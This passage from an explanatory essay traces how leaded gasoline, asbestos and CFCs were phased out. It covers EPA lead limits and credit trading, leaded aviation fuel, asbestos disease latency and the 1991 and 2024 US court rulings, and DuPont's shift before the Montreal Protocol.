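### Catalytic converters and the first limits on lead

The US Congress began to undo this dependence while dealing with other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel from cars. GM favoured the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that uses platinum to remove these pollutants, but lead ruins the platinum surface. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had that financial reason to defend lead.

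From the 1975 model year, new cars with catalytic converters had to run on unleaded gasoline. EPA required filling stations to sell it, and the new cars had fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. Carmakers could therefore rely on drivers finding the right fuel, which solved the problem Kettering had described fifty years earlier. Demand then shifted from leaded to unleaded gasoline as new cars replaced scrapped ones, so nobody had to give up a working car.

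To protect health, EPA also limited the amount of lead in gasoline. In 1973, when the average gallon contained 2.2 grams, it announced a series of cuts. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a panel of judges threw out the rules. The full appeals court reinstated them in 1976, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. Howard had argued in 1925 that such proof should be required. Further delays pushed the first limit back to October 1979.

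| Start | Limit for large refineries |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 grams per gallon, averaged over all gasoline |
| October 1980 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over all gasoline |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1996 | No leaded fuel for road vehicles |

The 1982 limit was numerically higher than the one before it because EPA now averaged lead over leaded gasoline only, instead of over all the gasoline a refinery made. Under the earlier rule, if half of a refinery's gasoline was leaded, an average limit of 0.5 grams per gallon allowed 1 gram in each leaded gallon. If the leaded share fell to 40%, the same limit allowed 1.25 grams. The earlier rule thus encouraged refiners to make unleaded fuel, but it also let them put more lead in the rest. Under the new rule, making more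 unleaded fuel no longer raised the amount of lead allowed in leaded gasoline.

### Why large refiners came to favour strict limits

EPA nearly did not adopt the new limits. In the early 1980s it considered relaxing its rules on lead in gasoline as part of President Reagan's programme to reduce regulation, and most refiners supported the idea.

Small refiners had the most to gain from keeping lead in gasoline. They made up about 60% of refineries and usually lacked the equipment to replace the octane that lead provided. Many had opened in the 1970s, when federal price and allocation controls favoured small plants, and had just lost that help.

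Several large refiners, however, had already bought equipment that could remove more lead than the rules required. If EPA relaxed the limits, their competitors could go on using cheap lead. If it kept the limits and ended the exemptions for small refineries, those competitors would have to pay to reduce lead too. Some of the large firms therefore decided that strict limits were in their interest. Past investment often helps keep an old technology in use, but these firms had invested in replacing it.

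In 1982 the Centers for Disease Control, a US health agency, released new evidence on the dangers of lead. The administration dropped its plan to relax the rules on lead in gasoline and tightened them instead. To make the tighter rules easier for small refiners to meet, the EPA let refineries trade lead credits.

Suppose a large refinery made 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline with 0.9 grams of lead per gallon, when the limit was 1.1. It would be 20 million grams under its limit and could sell that amount as credits. A small refinery that made 50 million gallons with 1.5 grams per gallon would be 20 million grams over, and could buy them. Together they would meet the limit exactly. Credits cost less than a cent per gram at first, so the small refinery would pay less than $200,000, which might be much cheaper than new equipment.

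In 1985 EPA also let refiners bank credits. A refiner that used less lead than the rules allowed that year could save the difference and use it by the end of 1987, while adjusting to the limit of 0.1 grams. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams. Newell and Rogers judge that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with fixed limits for each refinery.

Because the scheme limited the average amount of lead per gallon, anyone who diluted leaded gasoline could earn credits. Hundreds of large filling stations began adding alcohol to it and selling the credits to refineries. Errors in their reports slowed EPA's enforcement, and some sellers disappeared before anyone caught their violations. But the alcohol, which GM had passed over sixty years earlier, did help to reduce lead.

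### EPA's estimate of costs and benefits

Before it set the limit of 0.1 grams, EPA estimated what the change would cost and what it would be worth. These are its figures for 1986, in 1983 dollars, as Newell and Rogers report them:

| Effect of the 0.1-gram limit | Estimate for 1986 |
|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the lead | $608 million |
| Benefit to children's health and schooling | about $600 million |
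| Benefit from less of other pollutants | $222 million |
| Savings on car maintenance | about $900 million |
| Savings on fuel | about $200 million |
| Benefit from lower blood pressure in adults | more than $5 billion |

Even without the blood pressure estimate, the benefits come to about $1.9 billion, roughly three times the cost. The figure for children covers only medical treatment and extra schooling, not losses later in life.

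Lead corroded exhausts and fouled spark plugs, so car owners stood to save about $1.1 billion under the rule, more than its entire cost. This raises the question of why more of them had not already stopped using leaded gasoline.

Pump prices help explain why drivers kept buying leaded gasoline. EPA estimated that unleaded saved 0.17 cents a mile in maintenance, or $17 over 10,000 miles. A car that got 15 miles per gallon would use about 667 gallons over that distance. Unleaded cost about 7 cents a gallon more at the pump, so the driver would pay about $47 extra to save $17. EPA believed that unleaded cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to produce and that the rest of the price gap came from how companies marketed it. At a 2-cent difference, the driver would have paid only about $13 extra, less than the maintenance savings.

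EPA also considered banning lead completely in 1988. It estimated that this would cost refiners another $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million. But it waited because a ban could have damaged older engines that needed some lead. By the time the ban took effect in 1996, leaded fuel had fallen to less than 1% of gasoline sales.

Most of the decline in gasoline lead came from drivers replacing their cars. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the fall between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The limits brought the reductions about six years sooner than they would otherwise have come. The average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

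Refiners replaced about 40% of the lost octane by rearranging molecules in a process called isomerisation, and about a third with other additives. Most of the rest came from other refinery processes.

### The end of leaded road fuel, and the use that remains

Other countries often stopped using leaded gasoline later, although the substitutes were well known by then. In 1996 the World Bank called for a worldwide phase-out and estimated that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching. The European Union banned most leaded gasoline in 2000. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021. UNEP cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

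Small aircraft still use leaded gasoline. At the 1925 conference, Navy Commander E. E. Wilson called leaded aviation gasoline the only satisfactory fuel then available for the Navy's engines. The American ban of 1996 did not cover aircraft. About 175,000 piston-engine aircraft in the United States may still burn leaded fuel, according to Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), a letter from groups that want leaded fuel phased out sooner.

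In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a plan to end the use of leaded aviation gasoline by 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. Three high-octane unleaded fuels are candidates to replace it. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) explains that not every pilot can start using a fuel as soon as the FAA approves it. Each aircraft needs at least a new label, revised operating information and a logbook entry, usually from a certified mechanic. Some may need new engine parts.

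The makers of the three candidate unleaded fuels support mixing each one with leaded fuel, but not with the other two. A pilot with half a tank of one unleaded fuel can top up with leaded fuel, but not with a different unleaded one. This gives leaded fuel an advantage over all three for as long as airports sell it. If the three cannot mix, the country could split into regional fuel markets, and pilots might not find the right fuel along their route. Ryan (2026) reports in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* that the FAA plans to test mixtures and does not yet know what changes to aircraft will cost.

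Some pilots think these difficulties are an excuse. In *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, a post on a pilot's blog, Papaefstathiou (2026) complains that only four airports sell an unleaded fuel that the FAA approved for all piston aircraft in 2022, and blames institutions that think only about the short term. Both explanations may be partly right. Aircraft have also had nothing like the catalytic converter, which made new cars unable to use leaded fuel and so gave every filling station a reason to stock unleaded.

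Dependence on leaded aviation gasoline is strongest in Alaska, where many remote communities rely on small aircraft for medical care and essential supplies. Barges bring the fuel in summer, and airports may store it for a year or longer (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas*). Many rural airports have only one fuel tank, so they cannot easily offer unleaded fuel while some pilots still need leaded.

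## Why asbestos stayed in use for a century after the first warnings

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that a microscope had revealed the "sharp glass-like jagged nature" of asbestos particles, and that workers who breathed enough of them came to harm. The British government adopted a full ban 100 years later, in 1998. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, according to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to a set of case studies on early warnings.

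Manufacturers valued asbestos because its fibres resist fire and some are flexible enough to weave into cloth. Mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products, as Gee and Greenberg (2001) recount in *Asbestos: from 'magic' to malevolent mineral*. Asbestos around boilers saved energy, and asbestos brake linings saved lives. A writer in 1919 counted 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s and claimed that asbestos could have prevented 95% of them.

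### How asbestos causes disease

An asbestos fibre thick enough to see is a bundle of about 2 million finer ones, and wear or rubbing sets them loose. People can breathe these finer fibres deep into their lungs, where the fibres last for years because the body cannot easily break them down. They cause three main diseases:

- *Asbestosis* is scarring of the lungs, which makes breathing difficult. It usually takes ten or more years of exposure.
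- *Lung cancer* usually appears 20 to 25 years after a person first breathes the dust. Smoking makes it far more likely. Later studies found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 5 and smoking alone by 10, but that the two together multiplied it by more than 50.
- *Mesothelioma* is a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and it usually kills within a year. A few months of exposure can be enough to cause it, but it takes about 40 years on average to appear.

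The delay between exposure to asbestos and disease, called *latency*, hides most of the harm while use is growing. Suppose a country's use of asbestos doubles every ten years, and each tonne causes the same number of mesothelioma deaths 40 years later. This year's deaths come from asbestos used 40 years ago, when the country used a sixteenth as much, so officials who judge asbestos by those deaths will see only a sixteenth of the harm that this year's use will do. Even if they ban it immediately, annual deaths will rise for another 40 years, to sixteen times their present number.

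Real use grew less evenly, but the pattern was similar. Asbestos imports into what is now the European Union (EU) peaked in the mid-1970s and stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980. In 1999 the epidemiologist Julian Peto forecast about 250,000 mesotheliomas in the EU over the next 35 years. He expected British deaths from the disease to peak 50 to 60 years after British imports did.

### The evidence from 1898 to 1964

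Officials ignored Deane's report and similar ones by other women inspectors in 1909 and 1910. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry on industrial diseases in 1906, but added that factories were now taking considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust. Nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, again with little effect. Insurers were quicker to act, and by 1918 some in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

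In 1930, the medical inspector E. R. A. Merewether and the factory inspector C. W. Price published the first health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 current workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis. The rate was 66% among those who had done the work for 20 years or more and zero among those who had done it for less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the study missed anyone who had already left through ill health.

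In response, Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, along with medical checks and compensation. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so people who fitted or removed asbestos had no protection. Officials also rarely enforced the rules, bringing only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

Evidence on lung cancer took longer to emerge. Turner Brothers, a large British asbestos company, had checked three times for extra lung cancers around its Rochdale factory and found none, but its company doctor admitted to knowing no statistics. In 1953 the company asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study deaths among its workers. Doll found that those with 20 years or more of exposure had ten times the lung cancer risk of the general population. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.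 The government took another 30 years to accept lung cancer from asbestos as an industrial disease that qualified for compensation, and then only for workers who also had asbestosis.

Asbestos diseases took decades to appear, so companies could always answer findings like Doll's by saying that the danger was in the past. Anyone with 20 years of exposure had started work when factories were dustier. Murray had made much the same point in 1906, and a 1964 study of the Rochdale workers suggested that the hazard might have been "completely eliminated". Nobody could test such a claim for another 20 years or more, and by then the factories would have changed again.

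Healthy old workers also made asbestos look safer than it was. Deane had warned in 1898 that every dangerous trade has some survivors who seem to thrive on it. In the 1980s, workers at British asbestos plants still pointed to the pensioners who came to the annual party as evidence of safety, overlooking the workers asbestos had killed.

Mesothelioma was so rare that doctors could identify its cause without a large study. In South Africa in the 1950s, a local doctor, Sleggs, noticed several cases near the asbestos mines and sent some to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They asked families and workmates in the mining areas how each patient might have been exposed to asbestos. Of 47 patients, 45 had been exposed. Many had never worked with it, and some had played on waste dumps as children. The study, published in 1960, had no comparison group, but chance could hardly explain so many cases of such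 a rare disease.

In the United States, asbestos companies refused to let the physician Irving Selikoff see their records, so he used trade union records. Among 392 insulation workers with 20 years or more of exposure, 339 (86%) had asbestosis. Their lung cancer rate was seven times the normal rate, and several had mesothelioma. The British rules would not have covered these workers, because they used asbestos products but did not make them. By 1964, when Selikoff presented these results, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

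Britain did not update its rules until 1969, when it set a limit on asbestos in factory air without taking cancer into account. Peto later estimated that one in ten workers exposed at that limit would get asbestosis. A 1982 television documentary featured Alice Jefferson, who had mesothelioma at 47 after working at a Yorkshire asbestos plant for a few months. The government then lowered the limits and required contractors who removed asbestos to have a licence.

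Merewether and Price measured asbestosis in 1930, and controlling the dust at that point would have prevented many of the later cancers too. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, head of the European Environment Agency when *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) was published, writes in its preface that nobody knew of the danger of asbestos until it was too late to stop it. His claim is partly true of mesothelioma but not of asbestosis.

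### Who depended on asbestos

People who mined asbestos could depend on it even when its buyers did not. Canada was a major exporter, and its government defended the trade abroad. *The Precautionary Principle*, a book review by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, reports that when Chile decided to ban asbestos, Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, phoned the Chilean president to ask him not to sign the law. Losing a mine seriously harms a town, but that is a reason to help the town, not a reason for builders in Chile to keep using asbestos.

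By the 1970s, builders and factories could replace asbestos in most of its uses, and many American oil refineries had already insulated their pipes and tanks with mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s. Gee and Greenberg say substitutes spread slowly because asbestos companies formed cartels that held them back, and because asbestos was cheap, since its price left out the harm it did. The asbestos company Turner Brothers had its highest profits, almost £9 million, in 1965, when it was paying the widows of workers with asbestosis about £1 a week, an arrangement that had hardly changed since the 1930s. In 1994 the company arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims.

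Some users did find asbestos hard to replace. The designers of older cars' brakes had relied on it for heat insulation. By the late 1980s nearly all new American vehicles had asbestos-free disc brakes, but safe asbestos-free replacement parts for cars already on the road were harder to make. The older brake systems were *complementary equipment*, meaning equipment that works only, or best, with a given technology.

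Chlorine plants had a similar problem. They pass electricity through salt water to make chlorine and caustic soda, a chemical used throughout industry. A thin barrier called a diaphragm keeps the two products from meeting and reacting. Asbestos suits this job because it resists both chemicals. Each diaphragm lasts only one to three years, but the plant can last for many decades. Switching to another kind of barrier may mean rebuilding much of the equipment.

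### Why an American court overturned the 1989 ban

The EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979. It reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that no level of exposure was free of risk. In July 1989 it issued a ban on almost all asbestos products that would take effect in three stages by 1997. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later. That is about $2 million to $5 million per life.

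The industry sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban (Judge Smith, 1991, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*).

The most important obstacle to the ban was the wording of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law EPA had used. The act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. A ban was the most burdensome option, so EPA had to show that warning labels, workplace controls and other milder measures would not be enough. It had compared the ban only with taking no further action, because it thought any exposure carried some risk. The court said Congress had not asked for zero risk.

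The court also objected to the cost of banning particular products. EPA's own estimates included these:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

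These four products accounted for about half the cost of the ban but only about seven of the lives it was expected to save. Most of the benefit came from banning asbestos in brakes and similar products, which EPA expected to save more than 100 lives at a much lower cost per life.

The court praised EPA's work on brakes but overturned the brake ban too. A study commissioned by EPA had warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in older cars, and EPA had not worked out whether worse brakes would kill more people than the asbestos did. It had also declined to assess the cancer risk from substitutes. For pipes, the most likely substitute was the plastic PVC, and EPA had separately estimated that factories making PVC could cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year. The court's objection was reasonable, since a ban can do harm if the replacement is as dangerous as the original.

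The long delay between exposure and illness weakened EPA's case further. Economists usually *discount* future costs and benefits, counting them for less the further away they are. EPA had discounted each life from the date the worker would have breathed the dust, but the court said it should have used the date the worker would have fallen ill. The court's method makes a ban harder to justify the more slowly a substance kills. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing a death 40 years from now counts for only 0.31 as much as preventing one today, and at 7% it counts for 0.07 as much.

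EPA had counted only the lives the ban would save in its first 13 years, and argued that lives saved later, which it had not estimated, justified the high costs. The court ruled that an agency could not leave most of the benefits out of its estimate and then rely on them. The court was right that EPA should have estimated the later benefits, but their omission means the figures in the table understate what the ban would have achieved.

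A few bans survived, including those on flooring felt, some kinds of paper and any use that began after August 1989. EPA could have done the missing analysis and tried again to ban everything else, but it did not. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the law a dead letter after this defeat.

American asbestos use nevertheless fell by more than 99.9% from its peak in the early 1970s. Lawsuits probably contributed a lot. In 1973 the same appeals court had decided an insulation worker's case, *Borel v. Fibreboard*, which opened the way for thousands of other lawsuits. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it. By making companies pay for part of the external harm, the courts did some of what a tax would have done. But substitutes and stricter workplace rules were spreading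 at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the lawsuits caused.

### The British and European bans

European governments did not have to meet the same legal test. France banned asbestos in 1997, Britain adopted its ban in 1998, and in 1999 the EU agreed on a ban that its members had to apply by 2005. France allowed *essential-use exemptions*, which let a banned use continue temporarily when there was no adequate substitute. They applied only to existing products containing white asbestos (*chrysotile*), which many people considered less dangerous than the blue and brown types. France reviewed each exemption every year.

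The bans came late enough to meet less resistance than they would have in 1965. EU imports had fallen to 100,000 tonnes by 1993, an eighth of their 1980 level. British regulators had often followed the market. For example, when a government committee recommended banning blue asbestos in 1979, the industry had already stopped using it.

Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that people could use chrysotile safely with proper controls. It lost in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001. The appeal judges found that nobody had shown that such controls adequately protected builders and brake mechanics. They also ruled that France did not have to put a number on the risk, and that a government could rely on respected scientists even when most others disagreed.

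The WTO's judges and the American court reached almost opposite results on milder controls. The American court ruled against EPA because the agency had not shown that such controls would fail, while the WTO's judges ruled against Canada because it could not show that they would work. The two bodies applied different laws, so neither decision proves the other wrong. But asbestos diseases take decades to appear, which made either point hard to prove, so the outcome of each case depended heavily on which side had to prove it.

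Mines continued to supply countries that had not banned asbestos. World sales had peaked in 1980, according to Taenzer's *Asbestos: A Case of Adaptive Regulation*, but mines still produced about 2 million tonnes in 1998, and by then most users were in developing countries. *Climate change*, a 2019 opinion article from the British Safety Council, said companies were still mining asbestos in China, Russia and Brazil. Brazil's supreme court banned mining and exports in 2022, according to the EPA.

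### The American ban of 2024

In 2016, the US Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act and removed the requirement that EPA choose the "least burdensome" rule. EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable.

In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. It was the first rule from the new process, according to AIHA's *EPA Finalizes Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2024), a notice from an association of workplace health specialists. The ban covers chlorine plants, some industrial gaskets (seals between parts), brakes on oil-drilling equipment and replacement car brakes. EPA set a different deadline for each use, ranging from months to years. Chlorine plants must protect their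 workers with extra controls until they convert.

Replacement car brakes were no longer much of an obstacle to a ban. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) estimated that asbestos brakes made up 0.002% of that market and that alternatives cost about $5 more per brake. Most of the old cars whose brakes needed asbestos had worn out while the law remained unchanged.

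Chlorine production was the last large industry that depended on asbestos. Three companies still used it in eight plants, which were 42 to 83 years old and made up about a third of American chlorine capacity. EPA estimated that converting them would cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion.

EPA expected the companies to convert the plants over the coming decades even without the ban, so the ban only made them spend this money sooner. The new equipment would also use less electricity at many plants, and some of it would make purer caustic soda, which has sold for more. Over 35 years, at a discount rate of 3%, EPA estimated that the net effect would be between a cost of $7 million a year and a saving of $1 million a year. At 7%, which gives less weight to later savings, the estimated cost was $34 million to $43 million a year.

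EPA valued the cancers that the rule would prevent at only about $6,000 a year, although it did not count every use or disease. Less air pollution from power stations might be worth millions of dollars more. A ban justified by the cancer figure alone would have been unlikely to pass the 1991 test, so the change in the law mattered a great deal. The figure was low partly because the ban came so late, when few people still worked with new asbestos.

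The ban was still in force in late 2026. EPA began to reconsider it in 2025 but dropped the effort that July. Gelman (2026), a lawyer for injured workers, explains in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that Olin, a chemical company that had sued over the ban, withdrew its challenge in May 2026. On 19 November the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the first ban, dismissed the remaining challenges.

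It did so without deciding whether the ban was lawful. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the groups had properly shown that the rule harmed their members, which they must do before a court can hear them. The groups included chemical industry associations, which thought the ban too strict, and a union and health groups, which thought it too weak. The ban's survival is therefore weak evidence of how a future ban would fare. In September the same court had overturned EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride Rule*.

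### Asbestos already in buildings

The 2024 ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings, which EPA left to a separate review. It can kill people who never worked in the industry. Between 1966 and 1973, a medical student, later a surgeon, regularly used the tunnels under Middlesex Hospital in London, where damaged pipe insulation was shedding blue asbestos. The surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47, and in 2000 the family won £1.15 million in compensation.

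Installed asbestos is a form of lock-in. The owner of an old building may sensibly keep asbestos that a new buyer would avoid, because removing it costs money and replacing it costs more. Asbestos in good condition may therefore stay in place until the building needs major work or is demolished. Until then, someone has to keep it in good repair, and every plumber or electrician who drills into a wall has to know where it is.

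This dependence grows with every year of sales, even if buyers could easily have chosen something else. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated the effect of a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965, soon after experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993. The earlier ban would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of illness and death expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders expected in building and compensation costs. Greenpeace had an interest in a large figure, and the estimate depends on what builders would have used instead. Even so, much of the expected cost came from asbestos installed after the danger was known.

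## Why CFCs were withdrawn faster

When Molina and Rowland warned in a 1974 paper that CFCs could destroy ozone, nobody had yet measured any loss. Thirteen years later, governments agreed to halve CFC production, and by 1996 industrial countries had almost stopped making them.

James Lovelock, a British scientist, had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and they hardly react with anything near the ground. Molina and Rowland concluded that CFCs would drift upwards until ultraviolet light split them at 20 to 40 kilometres, and estimated that a molecule would last 40 to 150 years.

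Because CFCs last so long, they build up in the air even if production stays the same. In 1974 the air held about as much as factories made in five years. If a molecule lasts 50 years on average, about one-fiftieth of that amount would break down each year, which is a tenth of a year's production. If production had been frozen, the amount in the air would therefore have kept rising until it reached 50 years' production, ten times the 1974 level. To hold the amount at its 1974 level, producers would have had to cut output by about 90%.

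### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). Each chlorine atom (Cl) that breaks off a CFC molecule sets off two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to destroy more ozone. Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Because the chlorine isn't used up, one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The cycle stops for a while if the chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can free it again. The chlorine leaves the stratosphere only when its compounds drift down into the lower atmosphere.

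Molina and Rowland considered only reactions between gases, and acknowledged that scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine behaves on solid particles. This gap mattered most over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form in that air. NOAA (2026), the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, explains that interacting with particles in these clouds allows chlorine to destroy ozone.

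### Aerosol sprays had cheap substitutes

By the mid-1970s manufacturers used CFCs in sprays and cooling, to make insulating foam, and to clean metal and electronic parts. DuPont, which had also made tetraethyllead, owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

Sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. The CFC only pushed the product out of the can, so a company could use another gas in its next batch or sell a pump spray, and customers owned no equipment that needed CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them, and other large companies followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, reports that these decisions put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk before any federal limit existed.

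The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries adopted similar bans. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) calls these "zero-cost unilateral moves" because they required little research. Buyers usually have little reason to give up a product when the harm falls almost entirely on strangers, as it did with CFC sprays, but if the substitute costs no more, even a mild preference for the cleaner product is enough to make them switch.

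The American ban left DuPont and its American competitors with more factories than they needed, and the price of CFCs did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. Most European governments refused to adopt a similar ban, so European producers kept their aerosol customers.

### Other uses had equipment built around CFCs

The compressor, seals and lubricating oil in a refrigerator all have to suit its refrigerant. Electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to use CFC solvents, so even a company with a good alternative might have been unable to adopt it.

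CFC producers looked for substitutes. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s. Its chemists found several candidates, but these were too toxic or too expensive. Producers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at five times the price would add $4, or less than 1%. Even so, a manufacturer had no reason to pay the extra $4 while its competitors did not, because the buyer would get the same refrigerator.

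In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose them. The scientific case also seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1983 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and producers stopped their research on substitutes around 1981.

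CFC use then grew again. By the mid-1980s, refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in American aerosol use, and DuPont expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely.

### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Researchers had predicted a slow global decline and could not explain such a large, sudden loss. Some thought the cause might be natural. Governments had just signed a general agreement in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, but it did not limit CFCs.

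In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. They recommended limiting production to its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That September, after the Alliance made a similar announcement, DuPont said it supported international limits. EPA was then saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up.

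Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also had a commercial reason to change its position. Its main CFCs earned little. The substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of CFCs. But customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. Some large American refiners had favoured strict limits on lead for a similar reason. DuPont also preferred a treaty to a faster ban in the United States alone, which would have left its European competitors free to keep selling CFCs.

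The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998. Dugoua cites the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, who thought the result was in doubt until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his administration who opposed the treaty. Britain, the strongest European opponent, had also just finished its turn as president of the European Community.

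The signatories of the Montreal Protocol acted before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, whereas the makers of leaded gasoline had insisted in 1925 that only proof of harm should stop its use. Proof that CFCs were the cause came soon after the treaty, when research aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide over Antarctica. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter.

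*Du Pont*, a critical case study by campaigners, quotes the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, as having written earlier that month that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". McFarland, the only panel member from industry, joined Steed in recommending that DuPont almost entirely stop making CFCs. Senior managers accepted this in less than a week. Heckert later said that the company "didn't hesitate to act" once it had hard evidence. That is a fair description of those few days in March, but DuPont had ended its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because there was no market for them.

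### How the treaty dealt with dependence

The treaty's members tightened the rules in stages. In London in 1990 they agreed that industrial countries would end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. A target of 50% was a sensible start because users could make the early cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs, plugging leaks and replacing the remaining aerosols. The later cuts required new chemicals and equipment, and a deadline several years away gave companies time to develop them.

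The Montreal Protocol limited the production of CFCs but did not force owners to scrap equipment that contained them. Refrigerator makers had worried less about the price of substitutes than about existing machines becoming useless. The treaty let an owner keep a refrigerator until it wore out and have it refilled with recycled CFCs.

Members could also grant essential-use exemptions, as France later did for asbestos. Members agreed in 1992 that a use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society's functioning, and had no feasible and acceptable alternative. A country had to apply for a specific quantity, so the exemption did not become permanent by default.

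The most important exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to spray a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. Before changing the gas, a company had to show that the new inhaler delivered the drug safely. Drug makers eventually turned to HFC-134a, a chemical without chlorine. The most frequently cited patent in Dugoua's collection of patents on CFC substitutes combines this gas with salbutamol, a common asthma drug. American sales of salbutamol inhalers containing CFCs ended in 2008, 13 years after the general ban on production. The replacements were patented brands, and many patients had to pay more for them.

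Developing countries had a different objection. Industrial countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, so poorer countries saw little reason to pay for a problem others had caused. Yet poorer countries' use of CFCs was growing fast enough to undo the cuts elsewhere. The treaty gave them ten extra years to meet its limits, and their deadline for ending CFC production became 2010.

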